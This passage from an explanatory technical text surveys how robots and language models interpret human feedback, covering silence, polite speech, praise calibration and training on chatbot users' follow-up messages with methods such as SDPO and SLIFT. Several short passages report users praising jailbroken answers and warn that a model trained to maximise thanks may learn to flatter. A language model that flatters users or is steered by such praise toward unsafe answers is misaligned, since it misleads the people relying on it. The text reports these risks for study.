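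I-SABL (Inferring SABL) estimates the teacher's strategy. Once explicit feedback has revealed the right action in some situations, the learner can check how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions there. Suppose the tea robot already knows that the straight route past the vase is wrong. It starts with equal odds on the first three strategies in the table, so at first her silence is no evidence of whether an action was right. It takes the straight route twice by mistake, and she says nothing either time. The probability that she is reward-focused rises from 33 to 94 per cent. If she then stays silent after a new action, the probability that it was right falls from 50 to 21 per cent, almost as far as if the robot had known her strategy from the start.

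For each action in a situation, I-SABL's update reduces to a score:

α · (praises − criticisms) + β · silences

The weight α depends on the error rate, and β depends on the estimated silence rates. For the reward-focused teacher above, α is 2.2 and β is −1.5, so one silence counts about two-thirds as much as one criticism. For a balanced teacher β is 0, and for a punishment-focused one it is +1.5.

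The first user study compared SABL with two learners that averaged feedback as a numerical reward, one ignoring silence and the other scoring it as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the other two. This is good evidence for treating feedback as a signal of correctness, but the study didn't test whether interpreting silence helps, because the researchers set SABL to assume a balanced teacher, which made it ignore silence too.

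The second study did test the reading of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL. Only 26 people completed any training. Most had experience with dogs, so reward-focused teachers were common, which gave I-SABL a lot of meaningful silence to learn from. Its advantage would probably be smaller with mostly balanced teachers.

Loftin and colleagues also simulated teachers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right one.

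| Simulated teacher | Learner knows her strategy | Learner infers it (I-SABL) | Learner ignores silence | Learner assumes the opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward-focused | 65 | 69 | 153 | usually failed |
| punishment-focused | 51 | 76 | 191 | usually failed |

A learner that ignored silence took more than twice as long but still learned. One that reversed the meaning of silence usually failed to learn at all, because it took the teacher's silence about its mistakes as approval. These simulated teachers followed the researchers' model exactly, so I-SABL would have more trouble with real teachers.

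### When silence is safer to read as approval

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They had 26 people watch videos of Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The teachers did not respond to about 30 per cent of the actions. The researchers then trained learners on the key presses with Policy Shaping, the method described earlier that counts approvals against disapprovals, and compared different ways of reading silence.

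Learners that counted silence as approval scored best. The researchers also told half the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had done well, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They showed everyone the earlier videos again, mirrored so that people would not recognise them. Even learners taught by the second group did better if they took silence as approval.

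This is partly because the actions in the videos were mostly sensible. Cederborg and colleagues found that a learner did significantly better when told that every action in them was good than when told that every action was bad. An action that a teacher watched without comment was therefore more likely to be good than one nobody had tried, whatever she meant by her silence.

If a learner's action has a 50 per cent chance of being right, silence from the reward-focused teacher lowers that chance to 18 per cent. If the learner's actions are already right 90 per cent of the time, her silence lowers the chance only to 66 per cent, so the action is still probably right. Early in training, a robot can therefore reasonably take silence to mean that it probably made a mistake, and it can stop doing so once it is competent.

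Teachers who give feedback by speaking are silent more often than those who press keys. Suppose a householder says nothing about 95 per cent of the actions she likes and 80 per cent of those she dislikes, with the usual error rate of 0.1. One silence raises the chance that an action was right from 50 to 53 per cent. If she watches the robot do the same thing twenty times without comment, the chance rises to 94 per cent. Her silence carries no information if she isn't watching, so a robot that can tell whether she is facing it should count only the silences when she is.

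### Truth and kindness

Teachers also choose words to spare people's feelings, so a remark can mean less than it appears to. The rational speech act framework, a family of models of conversation, offers a way to calculate how much less. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses her remark by considering what this listener would conclude from it. A pragmatic listener then infers from the remark what the speaker thought.

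Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, apply it to politeness. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann wants to tell him the truth and also wants him to feel good. If the poem was bad, she can't do both. Her utility for a remark u about work of quality q is

U = t · ln P(q | u) + (1 − t) · V(u)

P(q | u) is the probability that the literal listener would assign to the true quality after hearing the remark. V(u) is how good the listener would then think his work was, from 0 to 3 hearts. The weight t is 1 for a speaker who cares only about truth and 0 for one who cares only about kindness. Yoon and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for longer remarks. The probability that the speaker makes a remark rises exponentially with its utility.

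Suppose a run by the tea robot is either good (3 hearts) or bad (0 hearts), and the teacher can say "terrible", "not bad" or "great". A literal listener would put the chance of a good run at 5, 60 and 95 per cent respectively. With these invented numbers, and remarks chosen in proportion to e^(2U), three speakers would describe a bad run like this:

| Speaker | "terrible" | "not bad" | "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
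| truth only (t = 1) | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| both (t = 0.5) | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| kindness only (t = 0) | 0% | 11% | 89% |

The learner calculates the same figures for a good run and applies Bayes' rule. The next table gives the chance that the run was good, assuming good and bad runs are equally likely beforehand. In the last column, the learner doesn't know which of the three speakers it is hearing and starts by treating them as equally likely.

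| Remark | Literal reading | From "truth only" | From "both" | From "kindness only" | From an unknown speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 95% | over 99% | 81% | 50% | 69% |
| "not bad" | 60% | 65% | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| "terrible" | 5% | under 1% | 1% | 50% | 1% |

Faint praise such as "not bad" is fairly strong evidence of a bad run when the speaker balances truth and kindness, even though its literal meaning favours a good one. She would probably have called a good run "great". Criticism such as "terrible" can be taken literally, because nobody says it to be kind.

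Each remark is also evidence about the speaker. After one "terrible", the probability that she cares only about truth rises from 33 to 76 per cent. Occasional criticism therefore makes her praise more useful. If she calls the next run "great", the chance that it was good is 93 per cent, compared with 69 per cent if she had never criticised anything.

*Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, by Yoon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 202 people chose remarks for speakers who wanted to be informative, kind or both. For poor work, they chose more negations, such as "not terrible", when the speaker had both goals than when the speaker had only one. In the full model, the speaker has a third goal of looking both honest and kind, which makes her favour indirect remarks like these. Yoon and colleagues report that this model predicted people's choices of words better than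 versions with fewer goals.

All of this concerns people talking to people about work they care about, and a teacher may see no need to spare a robot's feelings. Loftin and colleagues found reward-focused teaching in 24 per cent of sessions when the cartoon dog yelped at each punishment and in 10 to 14 per cent when it didn't, though the difference could be chance. The politeness may also be habit. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite speech as a mixture of strategy and whatever the speaker's community usually says.

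A language model could supply the probabilities this calculation needs by estimating how likely a blunt or a tactful person would be to make the remark about a good run and about a bad one. Zhao, in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key effects of human politeness. This finding is about how the models speak, and a model that speaks tactfully may still be poor at inferring what a tactful person thinks.

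### Whose praise to believe

A learner can discount a generous teacher's praise using only how often she praises good runs and how often she praises bad ones, without knowing why she is generous. If a teacher says "great" after 95 per cent of good runs and 80 per cent of bad ones, her "great" raises the chance that a run was good from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. If another teacher says it after 70 per cent of good runs and 10 per cent of bad ones, her "great" raises the chance from 50 to 88 per cent.

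When neither teacher says "great", the generous teacher becomes the more informative of the two, because the chance of a good run falls to 20 per cent for her, compared with 25 per cent for the selective teacher.

Small children already discount praise in this way. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018) showed people videos of two teachers, each judging six shapes that a boy had traced, three well and three badly. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six. The other said it only about the three good ones and called the rest "okay" in an equally friendly tone. Participants then chose between two tracings they couldn't see, one praised by each teacher.

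Of 86 adults, 87 per cent chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised. Of 40 four- and five-year-olds choosing between their own tracings, 73 per cent did the same. The children might simply have trusted whoever gave less praise, so in a third experiment both teachers praised three tracings, but one praised the three bad ones. Of 23 four-year-olds, 74 per cent chose the tracing praised by the teacher whose earlier praise had been accurate.

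Adults also understood the generous teacher's motive, and 93 per cent picked her as the one trying to be nice. The children did no better than chance on that question, at 55 per cent. They seem to have learned whose praise to trust without working out why, as a learner that only counts frequencies would. But they could see the boy's tracings and judge which were good, whereas a robot often can't judge its own runs.

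### The case for taking people literally

Every pragmatic reading relies on a guess about the teacher, which may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that a learner that is unsure of its guess should take people literally. Their example is a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether people may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who is only trying to reach the goal, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is trying to teach will always take the grass to show that it is allowed.

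Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that walking on the grass is allowed, and then she takes the pavement. If the robot assumes she is literal, it lowers the chance to 33 per cent. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers the chance to 0, and may be certain of something false if she was just walking. A robot that wrongly takes a teacher literally just learns less than it could have.

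Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which person and robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. With a person who is teaching, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best possible response to such a person.
2. The literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with a literal one, because she has adapted her behaviour to help that robot.
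3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best possible response to her.

It follows that taking a teaching person literally is never worse than treating a literal person as if she were teaching.

They then used data from 60 people who had moved a figure around a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or costly. Some played only for their own points, and others knew that a learner would study their moves. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with those who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the costly colours slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, though possibly by chance. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pragmatic robot more.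 They also had the robot estimate how much each person was teaching, and report that this made no difference.

This is a serious objection to fixed pragmatic rules, such as the 2021 learner's rule that any feature the teacher doesn't mention is probably bad. Loftin and colleagues' results with simulated teachers also support this objection, since a learner that ignored silence learned slowly and one that misread it usually failed.

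The proof is a weaker argument against adjusting for politeness. Its second step assumes that the person's departure from literal behaviour helps a literal robot, but kindness hurts one. In the tea example, the speaker who balances truth and kindness calls a bad run "not bad" or "great" three-quarters of the time, and a literal learner would take both as signs of a good run. The blunt speaker does this 15 per cent of the time. The proof doesn't show which mistake is worse when the teacher's habits make her remarks less informative.

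The learner can also infer the speaker's habits instead of assuming them. Sumers and colleagues cite the risk that Milli and Dragan describe, and they designed their mushroom listener to infer together how far ahead the speaker was thinking and what she valued. It did better than the literal listener and listeners with a fixed assumption about the speaker. I-SABL's results with live teachers support the same approach.

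Those two successes and the failure reported by Milli and Dragan involved different kinds of evidence. It is hard to infer how much someone is teaching from a few walks across a grid. Silence rates and favourite words are frequencies, which the learner can count whenever it has another way of knowing whether the action was right. Habits of speech therefore seem likely to be easier to infer, but none of these studies tested that on people talking freely.

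The learner can estimate these frequencies as it adjusted its ratings of single words, by starting from an average speaker. Say the average person calls 80 per cent of good runs and 40 per cent of bad ones "great", and the learner treats each figure as worth five observations. At first, hearing "great" raises the chance of a good run from 50 to 67 per cent. The robot then makes ten runs known to be good and ten known to be bad because it dropped the cup. If she says "great" after all ten good runs and nine of the bad ones, her estimated rates become 93 and 73 per cent, and "great" now raises the chance only to 56 per cent. Recordings like those used for calibration would work just as well, without the robot having to drop the cup ten times.

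## Learning from users' remarks to language models

Chatbot users comment on answers without meaning to teach anything, writing "perfect, thanks" or "that's not what I asked". These remarks appear in follow-up messages, the users' next messages after an answer. Two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each hold about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two anonymous models and choose the better answer. For WildChat, researchers gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for their conversation logs.

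The learner is a language model, and its action is an answer that may be hundreds of words long. Nobody has listed the features of a good answer or asked the users to judge. A designer who wants to learn from users' remarks first has to find them.

### Finding the remarks

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) prompted a language model to find feedback in the Chatbot Arena conversations and sorted it into praise and four kinds of complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same five kinds:

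| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| praise | "Great job!" |
| rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments" |
| saying that the answer is wrong | "That's wrong" |
| saying that it is wrong and correcting it | "That's wrong, the meeting is on Friday" |
| asking for something that was missing | "Can you label the y-axis?" |

Two of the four kinds of complaint don't require any critical words. Someone who rephrases a question and asks it again is probably dissatisfied, but sentiment scoring would not detect that from the message.

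Liu and colleagues labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand. Pairs of labellers agreed fairly well on whether a message was praise, complaint or neither (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and less well on the exact kind (0.60). Liu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with the earlier researchers' prompt and with their own, which included examples.

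The easier test used short excerpts that nearly always ended in feedback. The new prompt found 69 per cent of that feedback, compared with 45 per cent for the old one. In whole conversations, the new prompt found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback. It did worse on praise, where 26 per cent of the messages it labelled as praise were correct and it found 32 per cent of all praise. The old prompt did much better on praise, with 70 per cent of its labels correct and all the praise found, but it mistook most ordinary messages for feedback.

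These figures are shaky. Accuracy on whole conversations was 42 per cent for detecting feedback and 55 per cent for classifying messages as praise, complaint or neither. That is impossible if both tests covered the same messages, because a correct answer to the second question implies a correct answer to the first. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, but no detector can be much more reliable than the human labels used to check it.

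### How often people comment

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. WildFeedback, a dataset that Shi and colleagues drew from WildChat in 2024, contains conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for corrections. According to *Feedback by Design*, only 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations (3.8 per cent) contained feedback. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labelled from WildChat, and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

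Part of the gap comes from which conversations each study counted. The 3.8 per cent is a share of all conversations, including those that end after one answer. The hand-labelled WildChat conversations averaged six user messages, and people who write that many have often not got what they wanted. The Chatbot Arena conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled came from the earlier team's feedback dataset, so they were bound to contain feedback. An automatic filter also misses remarks that a person would catch. Feedback therefore seems common in long conversations but rare overall.

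Most of the feedback in users' remarks to language models is negative. Liu and colleagues found little praise at any point in a conversation, and users in WildFeedback expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. In contrast, teachers who trained learners with key presses nearly always gave more reward than punishment. Chat users have no reason to encourage the model, since they can leave once they have their answer.

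### What people praise

Praise is rare, and it does not always mark a good answer. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random from each collection, and scored them for toxicity. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. When the researchers read the conversations, they found users thanking the model for answering inappropriate requests that it should have refused. In Chatbot Arena, many of the praised answers followed attempts to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to talk it out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

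Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere, so users mostly complained about poor answers.

Requests that lead to praise also differ from other requests. Liu and colleagues rated requests on seven criteria, such as whether they were specific or called for creativity. In WildChat, 55 per cent of the requests that led to praise called for creativity, compared with 24 per cent of random ones. In Chatbot Arena, requests that led to praise scored worse than random ones on six of the seven criteria. A model trained to earn praise would therefore learn partly from the people who happen to give it, such as those asking for stories or for forbidden instructions.

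People may also praise an answer they can't check. *Feedback by Design*, which interviewed 16 regular chatbot users, lists verifiability among four barriers to good feedback. A user who can't tell whether legal advice is sound can still thank the chatbot for it, so a learner trained to maximise thanks may learn to flatter.

### Three ways to use a complaint

In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Training methods differ in how much of the objection they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders them from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to one number.

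The simplest methods reduce the user's remark to a single score for the answer, here −1, and training makes the whole answer less likely, including the correct "YES". In the same way, "not a good move" after a whole trip across the rug would count against every step.

Preference pairs keep more information because they show what the user wanted instead. If a user objects to an answer and the model then replies with a bare "YES", the designer can pair the two answers and train the model to prefer the later one. WildFeedback supplies training data in this form. This method relies on the corrected answer being a better reply to the original request, and often it isn't. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to rate answers, to compare the answers given before and after complaints. In Chatbot Arena, it rated the later answer higher 58 per cent of the time when it was given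 the complaint and 25 per cent when it was given only the original request. In WildChat the figures were 74 and 29 per cent. If someone asks for an email and then wants it more formal, the formal version is a better reply to the two messages together, but may be a worse reply to the first one alone.

A third approach, hindsight conditioning, gives the model the objection and measures how its view of its own answer changes.

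### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). It uses the fact that a language model which has read a complaint can usually tell what was wrong. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it gives each possible next token a probability. SDPO works in four steps:

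1. The model answers a request x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the user sends a follow-up message o.
2. The program adds o to the original request, under the words "The following is a future user message", and tells the model to let it guide the answer.
3. The model does not write a new answer. It goes through the old one and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token, given the tokens before it.
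4. The credit for each token is the change in the logarithm of its probability:

A_i = ln π(y_i | x, o, y₁ … y_{i−1}) − ln π(y_i | x, y₁ … y_{i−1})

Here π is the model's policy, as before. Kleine Buening and colleagues published the credits for the water example only as a coloured figure, but invented probabilities show how the calculation works:

| Token | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Credit |
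|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The comma gets nearly all the blame because the answer should have stopped after "YES", which is kept. The user objected to the later words too, but they get little blame. Once the model has written "YES, water", the next word is almost certainly "is", with or without the objection.

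The training step has the same form as the one in COACH, the algorithm that uses a teacher's score as an advantage:

change in θ = α · Σ A_i · ∇ ln π(y_i | x, y₁ … y_{i−1})

This training step makes the comma after "YES" less likely even when the model has not seen the objection. Most of the lost probability goes to the most likely alternative, ending the answer there, so the model should stop after "YES" the next time someone asks for a one-word answer. In COACH a person supplies the score, whereas in SDPO the model works out a score for every token from what the person wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the SDPO step is, on average, the same as training the model to imitate the version of itself that has read the follow-up message.

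They also offer a theory of why the credit measures what the user wants, which works for praise better than for complaints. It assumes that the model uses the follow-up message as Bayes' rule would. The credit for a whole answer y is then

ln P(o | x, y) − ln P(o | x)

or how much likelier the message is after this answer than after answers in general. "Great, thanks" is likelier after a good answer, so a good answer gets positive credit. But "I said YES or NO only" is also likelier after the answer that provoked it. If users send it after 30 per cent of answers that add a sentence and never after a bare "YES", and half of all answers add a sentence, the offending answer gets ln(0.30/0.15), or +0.7. Strict Bayesian reasoning would reinforce the mistake. SDPO can avoid this because its prompt tells the model to treat the message as guidance for a new answer, and a good model takes the hint.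 The researchers themselves describe the assumptions as idealised.

Messages that aren't feedback should have little effect. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes "What is 27*4?" The credits for the email were all close to zero. In some other cases, a change of subject produced weak positive credit, so the model seems to treat moving on as mild approval. SDPO therefore doesn't need a separate detector, unlike a method that must first decide whether a message is praise.

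### What SDPO gained

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on a subset of WildFeedback with about 20,000 conversations, of which roughly 6,000 contain no follow-up message. The other 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each made up of a request with its history, an answer and the message that followed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models were trained on feedback about other models' answers.

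They trained four open models and tested each before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the learner's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. ArenaHard has a set of hard prompts, mostly maths and coding, and a set of creative writing prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
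|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Scores on AlpacaEval and IFEval improved for all four models, but many of the gains are under two points, and Kleine Buening and colleagues report no margins of error. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, had the biggest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts. The researchers suspect that smaller models interpret follow-up messages less reliably. A model that misreads an objection will train on its misreading, and the method has no outside check to prevent this.

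When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so SDPO wasn't improving models by imitating GPT. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Choosing conversations that contained feedback raised the AlpacaEval score to 51.9, roughly doubling the gain. The researchers did not train on praise and complaints separately, and WildFeedback selects for dissatisfaction and requests for revision, so the results are mainly evidence about complaints.

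SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a language model to simulate a user who liked short, casual, simple summaries. After 50 comments from this user, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85 per cent of cases, and after 200 in over 95 per cent. When the simulated user reversed its preferences after 250 comments, the model adapted. But this user commented on every answer, briefly and only about style, and real users are seldom so diligent. The researchers also warn that SDPO cannot tell honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, so the users who praised jailbroken answers would be training it too.

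### Gains on easy questions

Liu and colleagues reached a less encouraging result a year earlier with a different method. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random requests, and with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer. Each training set except the one for KTO contained 20,000 conversations.

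They tested the results on MTBench, 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, a set of requests from real users that are about five times as long. These are the scores after training on WildChat (WildBench scores can be negative):

| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
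| new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| new answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| new answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on MTBench. On WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and it left Vicuna below its starting point. Mistral's large WildBench gains came from imitating a stronger model, and they were largest when the requests were unrelated to feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. Training on complaints encourages a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

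KTO comes closest in this table to training on praise, and its results were mixed. This is only weak evidence against the approach, because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect praise. If GPT-4o-mini was as inaccurate on the training data as on the labelled conversations, about three-quarters of the "praised" answers had received no praise. The complaints have the same problem, since only 30 per cent of the messages it marked as complaints in the labelled conversations were complaints.

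SDPO needs no detector and used newer models, which may explain some of its better results. The two studies share no benchmark, so their results can't be compared directly. In both, though, follow-up messages helped most with everyday requests, and the losses appeared on hard ones, for Qwen3-4B and for Qwen3-8B trained on random conversations.

### Sorting a remark before learning from it

Chat users often combine feedback with new requests in one message. "The date is wrong, and can you use a kitchen analogy? Also write me a poem" contains a correction, a preference and a new request. A method that treats the whole message as a judgment of the last answer can teach the model to use kitchen analogies in unrelated answers.

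Some recent work sorts users' messages before learning from them. *Feedback by Design* describes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a 2025 method that learns from WildChat and separates follow-up messages that revise the last answer from those that start a new task. Only a minority of messages contain an explicit correction.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort the parts of each message. Their system, SLIFT, has the language model split a message into separate points and label each one according to its relation to the original request:

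- Fix: every acceptable answer must have this property, such as the right date.
- Spec: some acceptable answers have the property and others don't, such as the kitchen analogy.
- Null: the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the poem.

SLIFT uses fix points to change the model's default behaviour and makes no change for null points. It trains a small set of extra weights on the fix points with SDPO, and adds a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. It uses spec points to train a second set of weights. This second set takes a request and a draft answer, and either leaves the draft alone or outputs what to add.

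In the WildChat-based data that Li and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B labelled 19 per cent of the points Fix, 43 per cent Spec and 38 per cent Null. A point that names no specific property of the answer is labelled Null, so a bare "great" or "wrong" would be Null, while "I love the kitchen analogy" would be Spec. SLIFT in effect learns from praise only when the user says what she liked.

Li and colleagues compared this with training on corrected answers (SFT), on preference pairs (DPO) and on the whole message (SDPO). The scores are averages on MemoryBench, a test in which another language model plays the user:

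| Training | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| corrected answers (SFT) | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| preference pairs (DPO) | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| whole message (SDPO) | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Fix points only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

None of the three earlier methods did much better than no training. Using only the Fix points beat all three, which suggests that much of the harm came from learning too much from each message. When Li and colleagues trained the default behaviour on both Fix and Spec points, the score for Ministral3-14B fell from 53.2 to 51.1. When they trained the second set of weights only on cases that needed a change, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because the model then edited answers that were already right.

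Gains from real users' messages were smaller. SLIFT raised Ministral's win rate over the logged answers by about one point on held-out WildChat requests, although it raised the model's scores by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. The quality of the messages was probably part of the reason. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first follow-up to each request was relevant to the answer, showed what was wrong, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated users' messages met all four conditions in 97 per cent of cases, and real users' messages in 50 per cent. With the two groups matched by type of task, the figures were 97 and 54 per cent. Results from simulated users, including the quick personalisation with SDPO, therefore probably overstate what a deployed chatbot would learn.

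### Users who say nothing

Every method so far learns from users who reply. A user may read a good answer and close the window without replying, so a learner shouldn't count the lack of a reply as disapproval.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction for signals such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also in a situation in which she would act on liking it. Let p be the probability that she likes the answer and t the probability that she would act. If she doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it anyway is

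p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t)

Suppose an answer has a prior probability p of 0.6 of pleasing the user, and she copies an answer that pleases her with probability t but never copies one that doesn't. People often copy factual answers into documents, so t may be 0.8 for those, and an uncopied answer then has a 23 per cent chance of having pleased her. People hardly ever copy anything from a casual chat. With t at 0.05, the chance is 59 per cent, so her not copying the answer gives the learner almost no information. I-SABL makes the same calculation for a silent dog trainer, except that here the silence rate depends on the kind of answer as well as on the person.

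Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t, then uses the formula to calculate how much each uncopied answer should count as liked. They tested it on three datasets of answers with known ratings, after hiding most of the ratings behind simulated copying. On one dataset, the estimates explained 52 per cent of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 15 per cent for a method that counted every uncopied answer as disliked. ImplicitRM's advantage shrank when users acted on most of the answers they liked.

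The correction depends on separating the share of users who like an answer from the share of those who copy it, but the logs record only the product of the two. They would show 30 per cent of users copying an answer whether 60 per cent liked it and half of those copied it, or half liked it and 60 per cent of those copied it. The researchers' proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these hidden groups are right. The researchers also assume that copying always means approval, and they did not test the method on real copying.

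The reasoning about copying also applies to praise. A user who asks for a bedtime story may be much more likely to say "lovely" than one who asks for a tax rule, even if both are equally satisfied. If so, a model that learns from praise without correcting for this difference will favour the habits of storytelling. Remarks have one advantage over copying, because a complaint is clear evidence of dissatisfaction. The learner then needs separate rates of commenting for satisfied and dissatisfied users.

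### Praise from parents as the only reward

Chat logs mix praise with corrections and new requests, so it is hard to isolate the effect of praise. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) did so using parents' responses to young children in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* Parents rarely correct a young child's grammar, but they respond in other ways that might help. The researchers trained very small language models on up to 10 million words of speech addressed to children. They then trained reward models on recorded conversations to predict how parents would respond to an utterance, and fine-tuned the language models to earn one kind of response at a time. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a generated sentence is grammatical, for models first trained on 1 million and 10 million words.

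| Parents' response | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| reusing the child's sentence structure ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| asking for clarification ("huh?", "what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| acknowledging ("okay", "yeah") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| warmth ("that's amazing!") | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The gains from acknowledgements could be chance, but the losses from warmth were statistically significant. Training on warmth also made the models' sentences longer, which gave them more chances to make mistakes, but the estimates allow for length, so length doesn't explain the whole loss. Most likely, parents say "that's amazing!" about what a child has said or done and pay little attention to the grammar, so a learner that maximises such praise gets better at whatever delights parents.

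None of the responses improved the models' scores on tests where they choose between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A reward aimed directly at grammatical errors did improve those scores, so the models were able to learn. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, also found no improvement in grammar when they rewarded a model for being understood. In their experiment, one model summarised a passage and earned a reward if a second model could answer a question from the summary. When they also penalised long summaries, the first model started leaving out small words, as in a telegram.

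These models are tiny and the reward came from parents, so the results may not carry over to chatbots with adult users. But the contrast between "that's amazing!" and "huh?" fits the chat studies. A parent who says "huh?" hasn't understood the sentence, often because of its grammar. The closest equivalent in a chat log is a user rephrasing a question.

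## Checking a reading of remarks, and how failures show

A learner can grow more certain with every remark and still be wrong about what its teacher wants, because it calculates its standard deviations as if it had read the remarks correctly. In the shape-collecting game, one "excellent" left the learner almost certain of a value that no object could have. The designer therefore has to check the learner's reading against something outside the learner.

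The checks below are ordered from least to most effort: the sign of the score, the target, a reward known in advance, unfamiliar speakers and live sessions. The order matters because a learner that gets the signs wrong will fail every later check, and those failures won't reveal the cause.

### Signs

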